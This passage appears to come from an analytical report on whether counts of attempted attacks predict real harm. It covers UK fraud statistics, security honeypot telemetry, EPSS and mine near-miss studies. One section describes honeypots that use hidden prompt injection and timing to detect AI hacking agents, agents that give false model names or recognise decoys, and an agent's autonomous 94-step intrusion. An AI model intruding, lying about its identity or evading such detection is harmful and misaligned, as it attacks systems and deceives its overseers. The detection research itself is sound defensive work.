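The same report sets the £1.68 billion beside the £1.28 billion that criminals stole in 2025 through both kinds of fraud. A prevention rate calculated from these figures, 57%, has no clear meaning because it includes the losses from APP fraud but not the APP fraud that banks stopped, for which UK Finance publishes no figure.

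The near miss that the invented case illustrates falls into this gap. An employee who believes a cloned voice and orders a transfer has authorised the payment. If the bank's screening holds the transfer, it isn't counted as a case, because nobody has lost anything, or in the prevented sum, because that covers only unauthorised fraud. The national figures therefore omit it, even though the bank knows about it.

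The prevented sum is hard to interpret because UK Finance does not explain how its members value a theft that didn't happen. Suppose a thief with a stolen card tries to buy a laptop for £400 and then a phone for £250, and the bank declines both. The thief then buys shoes for £60 before the bank cancels the card. The bank could report that it prevented £650 (the sum of the declined payments), £400 (if it assumes the thief wanted one expensive item and was trying again) or £3,000 (the credit left on the card). The prevention rate would be 92%, 87% or 98%, although the loss would be £60 in every case. Under the first method, a thief who retries more often raises the prevented sum without trying to rob anyone else. A genuine purchase that the bank mistakes for fraud would also raise it, unless the bank later corrects the record.

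Bank figures can also change long after publication. UK Finance's first figures for 2024 showed a 20% fall in the number of APP cases, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. In the 2026 report, the restated fall is less than 1%. UK Finance says it restates its series when it receives corrections or additional information.

The newest figure for prevented fraud needs the same caution. Banks prevented £810.5 million in the first half of 2026, 7% less than the £870 million that UK Finance (2025) announced for the first half of 2025, but UK Finance may have since revised the earlier figure. Business Quarter reports that unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, which implies that UK Finance has cut its loss figure for early 2025 from £372 million to about £350 million.

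### Where the survey and the banks agree

The survey and the bank records show similar growth in one large type of fraud. The survey's "bank and credit account fraud", which roughly matches UK Finance's unauthorised cases, rose by 30% in the year to March 2025. The average incident in that survey dated from about April 2024, and unauthorised cases rose by 26% in calendar 2024. In the survey for the year to June 2026, the increase was 13%, compared with 11% in the bank records for 2025.

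This is much better evidence of a real increase than either series alone, because a change in how banks keep records would not directly change what people tell an interviewer. But the two aren't fully independent. In 90% of these frauds the victim had no contact with the offender, so many victims presumably learned of the fraud from their bank. If banks became better at spotting small thefts, both counts would rise even if fraud had not.

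Business Quarter reports that unauthorised cases fell by 17% in the first half of 2026, to 1.64 million. Given this agreement, the survey should begin to show the fall in 2027 if it is real. But *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Cifas, an industry fraud-prevention body, received over 220,000 filings in the same six months, its highest first-half total. Both series could be right, because account takeover and identity fraud drove the Cifas increase, whereas most of UK Finance's cases are remote purchases with stolen card details.

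### Do prevented sums predict losses?

If attempts give early warning of harm, a rise in the value of fraud that banks prevent should come before a rise in the amount that criminals steal. UK Finance's figures for unauthorised card, cheque and remote banking fraud, shown in the table, allow a rough test over ten years.

| Year | Prevented (£m) | Lost (£m) | Share prevented | Cases (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
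| 2016 | 1,388 | 769 | 64% | 1.86 |
| 2017 | 1,458 | 731 | 67% | 1.91 |
| 2018 | 1,662 | 845 | 66% | 2.65 |
| 2019 | 1,827 | 825 | 69% | 2.79 |
| 2020 | 1,616 | 784 | 67% | 2.91 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 730 | 65% | 2.91 |
| 2022 | 1,168 | 727 | 62% | 2.78 |
| 2023 | 1,252 | 709 | 64% | 2.73 |
| 2024 | 1,510 | 744 | 67% | 3.44 |
| 2025 | 1,681 | 703 | 70% | 3.81 |

The prevented sum does not seem to predict whether losses will rise or fall the following year. Losses rose only in 2018 and 2024, and the prevented sum had risen the year before each. But it had also risen the year before losses fell in 2019, 2020 and 2025. A forecast that losses would move in the same direction as the prevented sum had the year before would have been right in five years out of eight, compared with six for a forecast that losses would fall every year.

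The size of the changes supports the same conclusion. The correlation between the yearly percentage change in the prevented sum and the change in losses is about 0.5 in the same year, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only about 0.06 with losses in the following year. Ten years of data can't rule out a modest lead, and yearly totals would hide a lead of a few weeks, which might still be useful to a bank.

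There is a simple reason why the link is weak. If criminals attempt to steal a sum V and banks stop a share b of it, then

prevented = V × b and lost = V × (1 − b)

More fraud attempts raise both the amount prevented and the amount lost, while better screening raises the amount prevented and reduces losses. UK Finance treats the 11% rise in prevented fraud in 2025 as a further indication that attacks increased, but prevented fraud and losses combined rose by only about 6%. The rest of the 11% came from stopping a larger share of attempted fraud, which is also why losses fell.

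A single type of fraud can also distort the total. Banks prevented £551 million of cheque fraud in 2019, more than twice as much as in any other year of the decade. Without cheques, the prevented sum for 2019 would have fallen by 12% instead of rising by 10%. Since forgers choose the amount on a cheque, a few very large forgeries might have been enough to cause the rise. Leaving cheques out of every year doesn't reveal a lead either.

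As the last column shows, whether unauthorised fraud escalated between 2016 and 2025 depends on whether one counts cases or measures losses. The number of cases doubled, but the average loss per case fell from £414 to £184, and total losses fell slightly.

### A 62% rise in attempts and a 19% rise in losses

There is no data series for prevented APP fraud, but BioCatch, a company that sells fraud-detection software to banks, counts attempts. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, it says scam attempts rose by 62% in 2025. APP losses rose by 19% that year, and cases by 7%.

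If both sources covered the same scams, the identity from the first section would account for the difference. Attempts grew by a factor of 1.62 and cases by only 1.07, so the success probability must have fallen by about a third. The average loss per case rose by 11%:

1.62 × 0.66 × 1.11 = 1.19

Anyone who forecast losses from the attempt count, assuming nothing else changed, would have predicted more than three times the actual rise.

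But the two figures differ in coverage. BioCatch's comes from nine institutions with over a hundred million accounts, and UK Finance's from 35 firms. BioCatch counts what its own software and clients identify as a scam attempt, and the foreword doesn't define the term. Better detection could account for some of the 62% rise. The company also has a commercial interest in a growing threat, which makes its definitions more important but doesn't prove the number wrong. The same foreword reports a 140% rise in phishing attempts and a 16% rise in the activity of money mules, who move stolen funds through their accounts. The size of the rise therefore depends heavily on which activity one counts.

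Losses can also enter the statistics long after the attempt. UK Finance records an APP loss when a bank confirms the fraud, and victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded. Attempts in 2025 could therefore appear as losses in 2026 or later. In the first half of 2026, APP losses were 22% higher than a year earlier and cases were 25% higher, which at first sight fits this delay.

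Splitting 2025 into halves weakens that reading. UK Finance put APP losses at £257.5 million in the first half, which leaves about £319 million for the second. Losses in the first half of 2026 were £316 million. Cases over the same three periods numbered about 111,000, 137,000 and 138,000. The increase happened in the middle of 2025 and then stopped, so comparing the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025 makes an old rise look new. A single year-on-year percentage can't show whether attempts gave any warning of that rise, but monthly counts of attempts from before it could.

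Refund rules may have affected the case count too. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of APP fraud on domestic transfers, up to £85,000, which gives victims a stronger reason to tell their bank. However, cases fell by 8% in the first half of 2025, so the rules did not produce an immediate rush of reports.

### How many of these frauds involve AI?

UK Finance has linked the rise in APP losses to AI. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* quotes the trade body as saying AI created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals. This is plausible, but UK Finance's statistics have no AI category, so they can't be used to test the claim.

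The breakdown by type of scam gives mixed evidence. Losses from investment scams rose by 40% in 2025, and these scams often begin with fake advertisements on social media, which AI can help to produce. But the closest match to the invented voice-clone case is what UK Finance calls CEO fraud, in which a scammer poses as a senior executive. It fell from 461 cases in 2021 to 197 in 2025, the fewest on record, despite forecasts of a boom in deepfakes. Cases in which the scammer posed as the police or a bank fell from 29,406 to 6,016.

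If voice cloning were already driving up British fraud losses, we would expect to see the increase in these categories. The fall doesn't show that attempts are rare, since warnings and payment checks may be stopping more of them. It is also weak evidence about rare, very large losses. CEO fraud losses totalled £5.6 million in 2025, so one theft as large as the $25.6 million deepfake video call would have more than quadrupled that total.

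Banks are poorly placed to tell whether a scammer used AI, because the persuasion happens before the payment and mostly outside their systems. Increasingly, they can't even establish where a scam began, and a bank that doesn't know whether the victim received a phone call can't say whether the caller's voice was synthetic. In a subset of APP cases that UK Finance analyses, the share of losses with an unknown origin rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025.

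The FBI relies on reports from victims instead. Its complaint centre published an AI category for the first time in its figures for 2025. The category had 22,364 complaints, 2.2% of the total, and $893 million in losses, 4.3% of the total. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. AI may make fraud more damaging, or criminals may use it for the types of fraud that were already the most lucrative. People who lose a great deal may also think harder about how they were deceived, and so be more likely to report that AI was involved.

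Victims can be wrong about whether AI was used against them. Some will blame AI for a call made by a skilled human impersonator, perhaps because they have read about voice cloning or because being fooled by a machine is less embarrassing. Others will not know that a language model wrote the messages they trusted. Criminals can also use AI in ways victims never see, such as choosing targets or writing the code for a fake website. In the Crime Survey, victims had no contact with the offender in 79% of frauds, so they had almost nothing on which to base a judgement.

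The effect of these errors depends on two rates. Let s be the share of AI-enabled frauds that victims correctly identify, and f the share of other frauds that they wrongly attribute to AI. Then

reported share = true share × s + (1 − true share) × f

The complaint count alone can't show whether AI played a part in 10% of frauds or only 1%. Suppose it played a part in 10%, victims recognised it in 15% of those, and they wrongly suspected it in 0.8% of the rest. The reported share would be 1.5% + 0.7% = 2.2%, which matches the FBI's figure, and about a third of the complaints in the AI category would be mistaken. Now suppose AI played a part in only 1%, victims recognised it in 60% of those, and they wrongly suspected it in 1.6% of the rest. The reported share would again be 2.2%, but nearly three quarters of the complaints in the AI category would be mistaken.

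A rise next year also wouldn't show whether AI-enabled fraud is growing. Both s and f are likely to increase as people hear more about AI scams, which would make the category grow even if criminals changed nothing. The FBI's 2.2% also covers only the complaints that victims chose to make, so it may not hold for fraud in general.

Investigators could improve on this by examining a random sample of complaints, including ones that don't mention AI. Those matter most because there are so many of them. If investigators found AI in 5% of the 986,000 complaints outside the category, there would be about 49,000 hidden cases, more than twice as many as victims identified. This check would work best where evidence survives, such as a recorded call or a saved video. A short text message from a language model can look exactly like one a person typed, so in many frauds investigators could not tell whether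 AI was used.

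## Security telemetry: what counts of attempted attacks predict

Records of attempts are far larger in computer security than in fraud statistics, because software and network sensors automatically record activity, including attacks. This data is called telemetry. With millions of events, chance variation hardly matters. It is harder to establish what the sensors count as one attack and whether more attacks mean more harm.

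### How a sensor makes a count

A firewall logs the connections it blocks, and a mail filter logs the messages it rejects. A honeypot is a decoy machine that logs everything its visitors do. It has no legitimate users, so almost all of its traffic is suspicious.

Suppose an attacker checks 10 network ports on each of a company's 200 machines, tries 500 passwords on one machine and emails a fake invoice to 300 employees. The firewall logs 2,000 blocked connections, the machine logs 500 failed logins and the mail filter logs 300 rejected messages. An analyst would report 2,800 attacks by counting log entries, three by counting techniques or one by counting attackers. If the attacker checks 20 ports on each machine next time, the count of log entries rises by 71% and the other two counts stay the same.

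Published totals vary just as much. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes decoys that posed as servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports on similar decoys run by the company Vectoral. *When will my PLC support Mirai?* (Dodson, Beresford and Thomas) analyses a year of data from decoys that imitated industrial equipment.

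| Source | Decoys | Period | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OllamaDrama* | 4 | 84 days | 290,887 interactions | 2,793 addresses |
| Lenhard | 14 | 4 weeks | 426,832 requests | About 680 addresses that asked a model to generate anything |
| Dodson and colleagues | 120 | 1 year | 200,000 packets | 9 attempts to manipulate equipment through an industrial protocol |

The broad count is about 100 times the narrow one in the first row and 22,000 times in the last. In Lenhard's data, roughly three quarters of requests only checked what a server had available, such as which models it offered.

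Counts also depend on the type of decoy. The Ollama decoys each logged about 870 interactions a day, while the industrial ones logged fewer than two. Totals grow with the size of the network. For example, GreyNoise's *At The Edge Clear* (2026) reports 279.5 million sessions in one week of March 2026.

A few sources can account for most of the attack sessions in a count. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* reports that GreyNoise's decoys recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. According to a GreyNoise account quoted in *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, two internet addresses generated 80,469 sessions in eleven days. That is 88% of the total. Counting addresses instead of sessions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because one attacker can use many addresses and several attackers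 can share one.

### Why so many attacks do so little harm

Many people neglect basic precautions online, yet most get through each year unharmed. Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that this is because mass attackers must expect to profit over all their attempts. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

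Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the condition as

average gain per attack − cost per attack > 0

The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and turning access into money. Some attacks, such as mass phishing, are "scalable", meaning that doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Attacks that need work on each target are not scalable, and Herley considers these the majority of attack types. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he concludes that only a tiny fraction of users will ever see such attacks, because they are profitable only against unusually valuable targets.

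A hypothetical example shows how much crime this can prevent. A fraudster researches each target and then makes a tailored phone call. A successful call earns him €2,000 after the cost of moving the money. He can tell three groups of targets apart.

| Group | Targets | Chance of success | Expected gain per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finance staff | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | €100 |
| Owners of small firms | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | €10 |
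| General public | 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | €1 |

If each call costs €40 in time and equipment, only the finance staff are worth calling. The fraudster makes 1,000 calls and commits 50 thefts. Calling everyone else would produce another 600 thefts, but those calls would cost more than they brought in, so he doesn't make them.

### What changes if AI lowers the cost

Suppose AI does the research and makes the calls equally well for €5 a call. Small firms become worth calling, and the fraudster makes 21,000 calls and commits 150 thefts. At €0.50 a call, the general public is also worth calling, and the totals rise to 1,021,000 calls and 650 thefts.

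By then, attempts have risen about a thousandfold but thefts only thirteenfold, because each new group is harder to rob than the last. The success rate has fallen from 5% to 0.06%. An analyst who applied the old rate to the new number of calls would predict about 51,000 thefts, nearly 80 times too many.

Attempts also increase in jumps as costs fall. When the fraudster's cost falls from €40 to €11, his profit rises but he has no reason to call anyone new, so the number of attempts stays the same. If the cost falls further to €9, the number of attempts becomes 21 times as large. A steady count of attempts is therefore poor evidence that falling costs will have no effect, and estimating attackers' costs could give earlier warning of an increase.

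Cheaper attempts also reduce the need to choose targets well. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts. The attacker must therefore find a visible trait that is 500 times more common among viable targets than among others. If AI cut the attacker's costs a hundredfold, one success in 2,000 attempts would be enough, and the trait would need to be only five times more common.

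Other costs may not fall. Herley argues that stealing bank passwords is easy, but banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves depend on money mules, and each mule is useful only once or twice. If the fraudster's mules could handle only 200 thefts, he would stop at 200 however cheap the calls became. Ransom payments in cryptocurrency avoid this limit. States and people who attack for a cause also don't need their attacks to be profitable.

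AI could change how attempts relate to each other as well. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that today's worms and botnets repeat one technique, so against a given target they typically all fail or all succeed. The number of attempts then says little about the danger. If AI made every attempt different, the number would matter much more. With n defences that each fail with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attacks gets through is

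L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, five attacks have about a 0.1% chance of causing a breach, and five thousand have a 66% chance. Adding nine more defences of the same quality would bring the risk back below 0.1%, which is why Lohn finds that small improvements in defence can offset enormous increases in attacks. The formula also assumes that the defences fail independently. One stolen administrator password may defeat several at once, so extra defences may reduce the risk by less than the formula suggests.

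### The missing attacks on industrial systems

Industrial control systems run machinery in factories, power grids and buildings. Researchers had warned for nearly a decade that criminals would attack those connected to the internet, and in 2020 Dodson and colleagues asked why mass attacks had not happened.

Attackers had a real opportunity. About 100,000 such devices were visible online, and their industrial protocols let anyone who could connect send them commands. The researchers tracked about 10,000 devices over four years. More than 60% stayed connected at the same address for years, and fewer than a quarter ever received a software update.

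The researchers then looked for attackers in three places:

- **Decoys.** The security firm SecuriOT ran 120 honeypots in 22 countries. In the year to March 2019 they logged about 80,000 interactions, of which about 1,000 attempted to change how equipment behaved. All but nine of those were variants of Mirai, malware that infects devices such as routers and webcams, connecting to a decoy router.
- **Criminal forums.** A search of more than 70 million posts returned over 13,000 possible matches. After reading them, the researchers found fewer than 30 relevant threads.
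- **Infected machines.** They scanned about 150,000 Mirai-infected addresses a day for industrial devices. Fewer than 1% gave a usable response, and none of the infected machines was looking for industrial targets.

Dodson and colleagues attribute attackers' lack of interest largely to the thousands of dollars in test equipment and months of development an attack would have required, with no obvious way to make money from it. The devices came from dozens of manufacturers, and the largest group from a single manufacturer had fewer than 10,000 devices, compared with 1.2 billion connected devices in homes.

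Counting vulnerable devices or scans would have given a false alarm here. The nine attempts to manipulate equipment were a better guide, though Dodson and colleagues caution that decoys can't measure *targeted* attacks. An attacker who wants to disable a particular power station has no reason to visit a random decoy.

The study also predicted that criminal interest would grow as industrial devices came to use the same software as consumer ones. AI may also make these attacks easier by supplying expertise. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities in which the attackers used OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. The operation was targeted, so it doesn't show that mass attacks have begun. GreyNoise reported a three-week high in scans for industrial systems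 in March 2026, but such scans were also common in 2019.

### Predicting exploitation 30 days ahead

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), published by FIRST, an association of security response teams, is the best test of whether attack telemetry predicts anything. Each day, EPSS estimates, for every flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the probability that sensors will detect an attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days.

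FIRST's *The EPSS Model* describes a machine-learning model that learns which inputs tend to come before exploitation. The inputs describe each vulnerability and what has happened to it, such as whether someone has added an attack to a popular hacking tool. The records of exploitation come from honeypots, intrusion detectors and software on individual machines. To test the model, the developers train it on 12 months of data and compare its predictions with the exploitation recorded over the following two months.

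The current version of EPSS, version 5, came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* measures how well the model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.025. Version 5 scored 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares EPSS version 4 with an older rule that many organisations follow, which is to fix every vulnerability with a severity score of 7 or more out of 10. That rule required fixing half of the catalogue and covered about three quarters of the vulnerabilities exploited in the next 30 days. With EPSS version 4, fixing 6% of the catalogue gave roughly the same coverage.

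This is strong evidence that past activity and public information can predict *attempts*. It isn't evidence about damage, because FIRST counts any attempt as exploitation, even if the target wasn't vulnerable. In the basic identity, EPSS helps predict where attempts will occur but doesn't estimate the success probability or the harm per success. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* warns users never to treat the score as a risk score.

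Even among exploited vulnerabilities, the number of organisations attacked varies widely. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that half of exploited vulnerabilities are never seen in more than 0.02% of organisations, and that fewer than 5% reach more than one in ten. A forecast can therefore be right about whether anyone will exploit a flaw without indicating whether one company or thousands will face the attack.

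Changing the sensors also changes the forecast. After version 4 added malware data, the same cut-off score selected a different share of vulnerabilities. Empirical Security's *EPSS* says the new data probably caused the shift. Performance scores also depend on the data. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) gives version 3 a score of 0.779, which is higher than version 5's, but the two scores come from different data, so the difference doesn't show that the model got worse.

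CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre, criticises the EPSS process as opaque and notes that it depends on donated data that could disappear. EPSS also scores only published vulnerabilities, so it offers no forecast for uncatalogued flaws or for attacks such as phone calls that use a cloned voice.

### Telling AI agents from scripts

Most attacks on honeypots (decoy systems) come from simple scripts. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. If agents are becoming more common among attackers, honeypots should be able to detect the increase, provided they can distinguish agents from scripts.

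Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* uses two tests to identify AI agents among the visitors to a decoy. The first is prompt injection, in which the decoy hides instructions in the text it sends to visitors. A language model may follow them, but an ordinary script won't because it doesn't interpret the text. A human might also follow them, so the second test is the timing of the reply. Palisade calls a visitor that passes the first test a potential agent and one that passes both a confirmed agent.

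By December 2025 the project had logged 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones, or one confirmed agent per 5.5 million interactions. Even 14 overstates the number of separate attackers, since the project lists the 14 attempts as coming from seven addresses, two of them almost adjacent.

The counts of confirmed agents are too small to show a trend. An earlier report, *Hunting for AI Hackers LLM Agent Honeypot*, found one in the first 7.6 million interactions. The next 9 million included two more. These counts are consistent with agents having become several times more common or somewhat rarer.

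The detection probability may also have fallen. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injection is unreliable against frontier models such as Claude Opus 5 and alerts them that they are in a hostile environment. Palisade's test is therefore most likely to miss the most capable agents, and its count could fall while the number of such agents grew.

Pasquini and colleagues built decoys that instead require visitors to provide useful evidence before getting access. To get fake credentials, a visitor must name the AI model it uses and write several justifications for its request. Agents gave a false name, often that of a retired model, in 32% of test runs, but many also gave their real one. When the name doesn't help, a classifier compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. Delays and hidden strings help identify the harness, the software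 that connects the model to its tools. For example, one harness may abandon a slow request sooner than another.

The method picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. These figures measure how well the decoys distinguish known agents, not how many attackers use those agents. Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

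Behaviour alone can sometimes be enough to identify an AI agent. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes a visitor to one of Amazon's decoys, which offered invented tools. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the tools' descriptions, the visitor picked the one that returned passwords for cloud services. It then carried out 94 actions, about one every eight seconds, without a syntax error. A person could hardly have worked so fast, and a script written in advance would not have known about the invented tools.

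That case shows that an agent can attempt a long intrusion with almost no human help, but not how often this happens. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that policymakers lack the data to judge, and recommend that existing honeypot operators start recording agent activity. They also expect agents to vary their methods and blend in with legitimate agents, which would quickly make any fixed signature outdated.

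### Reading trends from a fixed sensor

Honeypots, like the bank's decoy phone numbers in the earlier example, measure change best when they stay the same. Analysts should also report addresses or campaigns alongside raw events, so that two busy machines can't produce an apparent surge. They should analyze the first weeks separately, because attackers take time to find a new decoy. Lenhard's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours and were getting requests from 700 to 1,000 addresses a day within a week. That rise reflects how quickly attackers found the decoys and shouldn't be read as a trend in attacks.

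The same caution applies to Amazon's finding, which Faisal also reports, that attacks on AI software rose by 800% in 2026. The figure is good evidence of growing interest among attackers if the number of decoys imitating AI software stayed about the same. If Amazon added many during the year, the extra decoys account for some of the rise.

The proportion of visitors who reach each stage can be more informative than the total number of visitors. If the share of Lenhard's visitors who ask a model to generate something rose from 6% to 20%, that would suggest a shift from looking for open servers to using them, even if the number of visitors fell. A single well-documented case is enough to show that someone is using a new technique, so decoys are useful for spotting a new kind of harm before anyone has suffered a loss.

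Decoys can't be used to estimate the other terms in the identity. They are built to be easy to break into, so an attacker's success against one doesn't show how likely an attack on a defended company is to succeed. They also hold nothing of value, so a break-in doesn't show how much harm a real one would do. Decoys also don't record crimes that bypass computer defences, such as the voice-clone call.

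## Near misses in industry and transport, and whether the lesson carries over to crime

A near miss could have caused real harm, unlike an attack on a decoy. Safety researchers have argued for almost a century about whether near misses predict serious accidents. The idea that they do comes from H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He estimated that of every 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers still draw these figures as a triangle, with the 300 at the bottom.

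Nobody can recheck Heinrich's ratio because his original data are unavailable (Yorio and Moore, 2018, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*). Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, describes the method given in Heinrich's book. Heinrich reviewed more than 50,000 accident reports and gave each accident a single immediate cause from his own list. He seems to have done all the coding himself, and he did not test whether a second person would have chosen the same causes.

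### Two claims in one triangle

People use the triangle to support two claims. One is that the ratio is stable, so a site with twice as many near misses will have about twice as many major injuries. The other is the common-cause hypothesis, that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes, so near misses can predict serious accidents. Wright argues that most of the research has confused the two claims.

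Near misses and major injuries can occur in a stable ratio without having the same causes. Suppose a factory has 300 near misses for every major injury, year after year, but the near misses come from wet floors and the injuries from an unguarded press. Drying the floors would prevent no major injuries. The ratio can also differ between workplaces where the causes are the same. Suppose worn brakes cause all the accidents and near misses at two haulage firms, one operating in a city and the other on motorways. The motorway firm has more deaths per near miss because its lorries travel faster.

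A forecaster needs the ratio of near misses to injuries to be stable, while someone trying to prevent accidents needs the two to share causes. But a stable ratio is fragile without shared causes, because either number can change without the other. If a factory's near misses come from wet floors and its injuries don't, drying the floors reduces the near misses, and the old ratio wrongly predicts fewer injuries.

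Later counts gave very different ratios. Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, analysed 1.75 million reports from 297 companies and found 600 incidents without visible damage for each serious injury. A German study estimated 70,000 near accidents for each death. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, with two new co-authors, rejected the common-cause hypothesis, noting that over 40 years the frequency of injuries in US industry had fallen by 80%, while deaths and permanent total disabilities had fallen by only 67%. Wright replies that the two figures look related because both fell so far over the same period. The figures don't firmly support either reading, because a shift from factory jobs to office jobs could have lowered both even if their causes were unrelated.

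### Following 27,000 mines

US mines are a good place to test whether minor events predict deaths, because the law requires them to report certain dangerous events even when nobody is hurt. These include unplanned roof falls, explosions, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. Yorio and Moore treated such events as near misses if they injured no one. They followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and calculated how events in one year changed the odds of a fatal accident at the same mine in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had a fatal accident in a given year.

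The table gives odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means each additional event was associated with 10% higher odds of a fatal accident the following year. The last column adjusts for the hours employees worked and for the other types of event.

| Event | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio after allowing for hours and other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
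| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The large fall from the first column to the second is mostly due to exposure. A mine with more workers has more of every kind of event, including deaths. After adjusting for this, ten more near misses in a year are associated with about 22% higher odds of a fatal accident the following year (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22). This association would be hard to see at any one mine, because fatal accidents are rare.

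The paper estimates that about 83 near misses would match the effect of one disabling injury. This figure seems to come from adding percentages, but odds ratios multiply. Since 1.08²⁵ is about 6.8, roughly 25 near misses would be enough.

Whether the results form a triangle depends on how one defines severity. They don't quite form one under the official categories, because a less severe injury was associated with a larger rise in the odds of a fatal accident than an injury that led to lost working days. Yorio and Moore then regrouped the mines by total days lost to injury. Compared with mines that lost none, the odds of a fatal accident were 2.6 times as high at mines that lost 1 to 16 days, 6.3 times as high at those that lost 17 to 100, and 17 times as high at those that lost more. This is the expected pattern, but they chose the cut-offs after trying several groupings and looking for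 noticeable steps, which may have made the pattern look tidier than it is.

In *Lagging or leading?*, Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020) did a similar analysis of 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017. Each near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal accident the next year. Permanently disabling injuries, the strongest predictor in the earlier study, were not a significant predictor in this one. The two studies share seven years of data, so their agreement about near misses is weaker evidence than it would be if the samples were separate.

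The later study also found that in the year after a fatal accident, a mine's near-miss reports rose by 67%, but its injuries did not rise significantly. A more dangerous mine would probably have had more injuries too, so the likelier explanation is that people reported more of what they saw. A surge in near-miss reports can therefore follow a harm rather than predict one. Near-miss reports could also surge after a widely publicised deepfake theft.

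### What the mines' near misses consisted of

*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the events from 2000 to 2012 by type. A dash means the type was not among the ten most common.

| Type of event | Deaths | Permanently disabling injuries | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 28.9% | 14.9% | 0.4% |
| Machinery | 18.8% | 23.9% | – |
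| Roof falls | 8.8% | 2.5% | 73.2% |
| Handling materials | – | 46.3% | – |
| Hoisting | – | 0.3% | 13.5% |

These percentages imply about 240 near misses for each death from a roof fall. For haulage, there were only about 95 near misses and more than 200 deaths. Trucks surely come close to hitting people more often than they kill them, but mines have to report a roof fall that hurts nobody and not a truck that stops just in time. The ratio of near misses to deaths therefore depends mainly on what the law requires people to report.

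It also raises doubts about what the near misses predicted. Nearly half of the mines were sand and gravel operations, which generally work at the surface and have no roof to fall. The model adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine. Underground mines could have both more roof falls and more deaths from other causes, in which case part of the 2% effect just reflects the difference between underground and surface mines.

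The results are also limited as evidence about escalation, because the models combine differences between mines with changes at each mine over time and don't report the two separately. The results may therefore show which mines are more dangerous without showing when a given mine is becoming more dangerous.

### Do minor and serious events have the same causes?

Wright tested the common-cause hypothesis on 240 incidents at one British railway company. Of these, 17 killed or injured someone, 25 caused damage and 198 were near misses. Each incident was assigned one or more causes from a list of 21, such as inattention, fatigue or poor maintenance, making 750 assignments in total. If the hypothesis is right, each cause should make up about the same share of the assignments at every level of severity.

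Only three causes differed significantly: training, procedures, and errors by people working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. All three were more common in accidents that hurt someone than in near misses. Wright calls this qualified support for the hypothesis.

The support is modest, because 17 injury accidents are enough to reveal only large differences. Wright also set a strict threshold for significance to allow for the number of comparisons. At the usual 5% level, two of the four broad groups of causes would also have differed significantly. In addition, companies investigate accidents more thoroughly than near misses. The injury accidents had 4.6 causes each on average and the near misses 2.9, so Wright compared shares instead of totals. But a formal inquiry is also more likely to uncover poor training or bad procedures, so two of the three differences could come from the depth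 of the investigation.

In a later test, Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf looked at trains that passed a red signal on the Dutch railways (*Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, 2007). They found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. The comparison is narrower because every incident began with the same mistake.

The results are less favourable across different kinds of work. *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, from the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP), describes a study of seven multinational companies with about a million workers. The researchers read accident reports and judged whether each accident could realistically have caused a death or serious injury if repeated. On average 21% could have, though among non-serious injuries the share ranged from 10% at one company to 36% at another. A fall from a height had much more potential to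 kill than a back strain from lifting a box.

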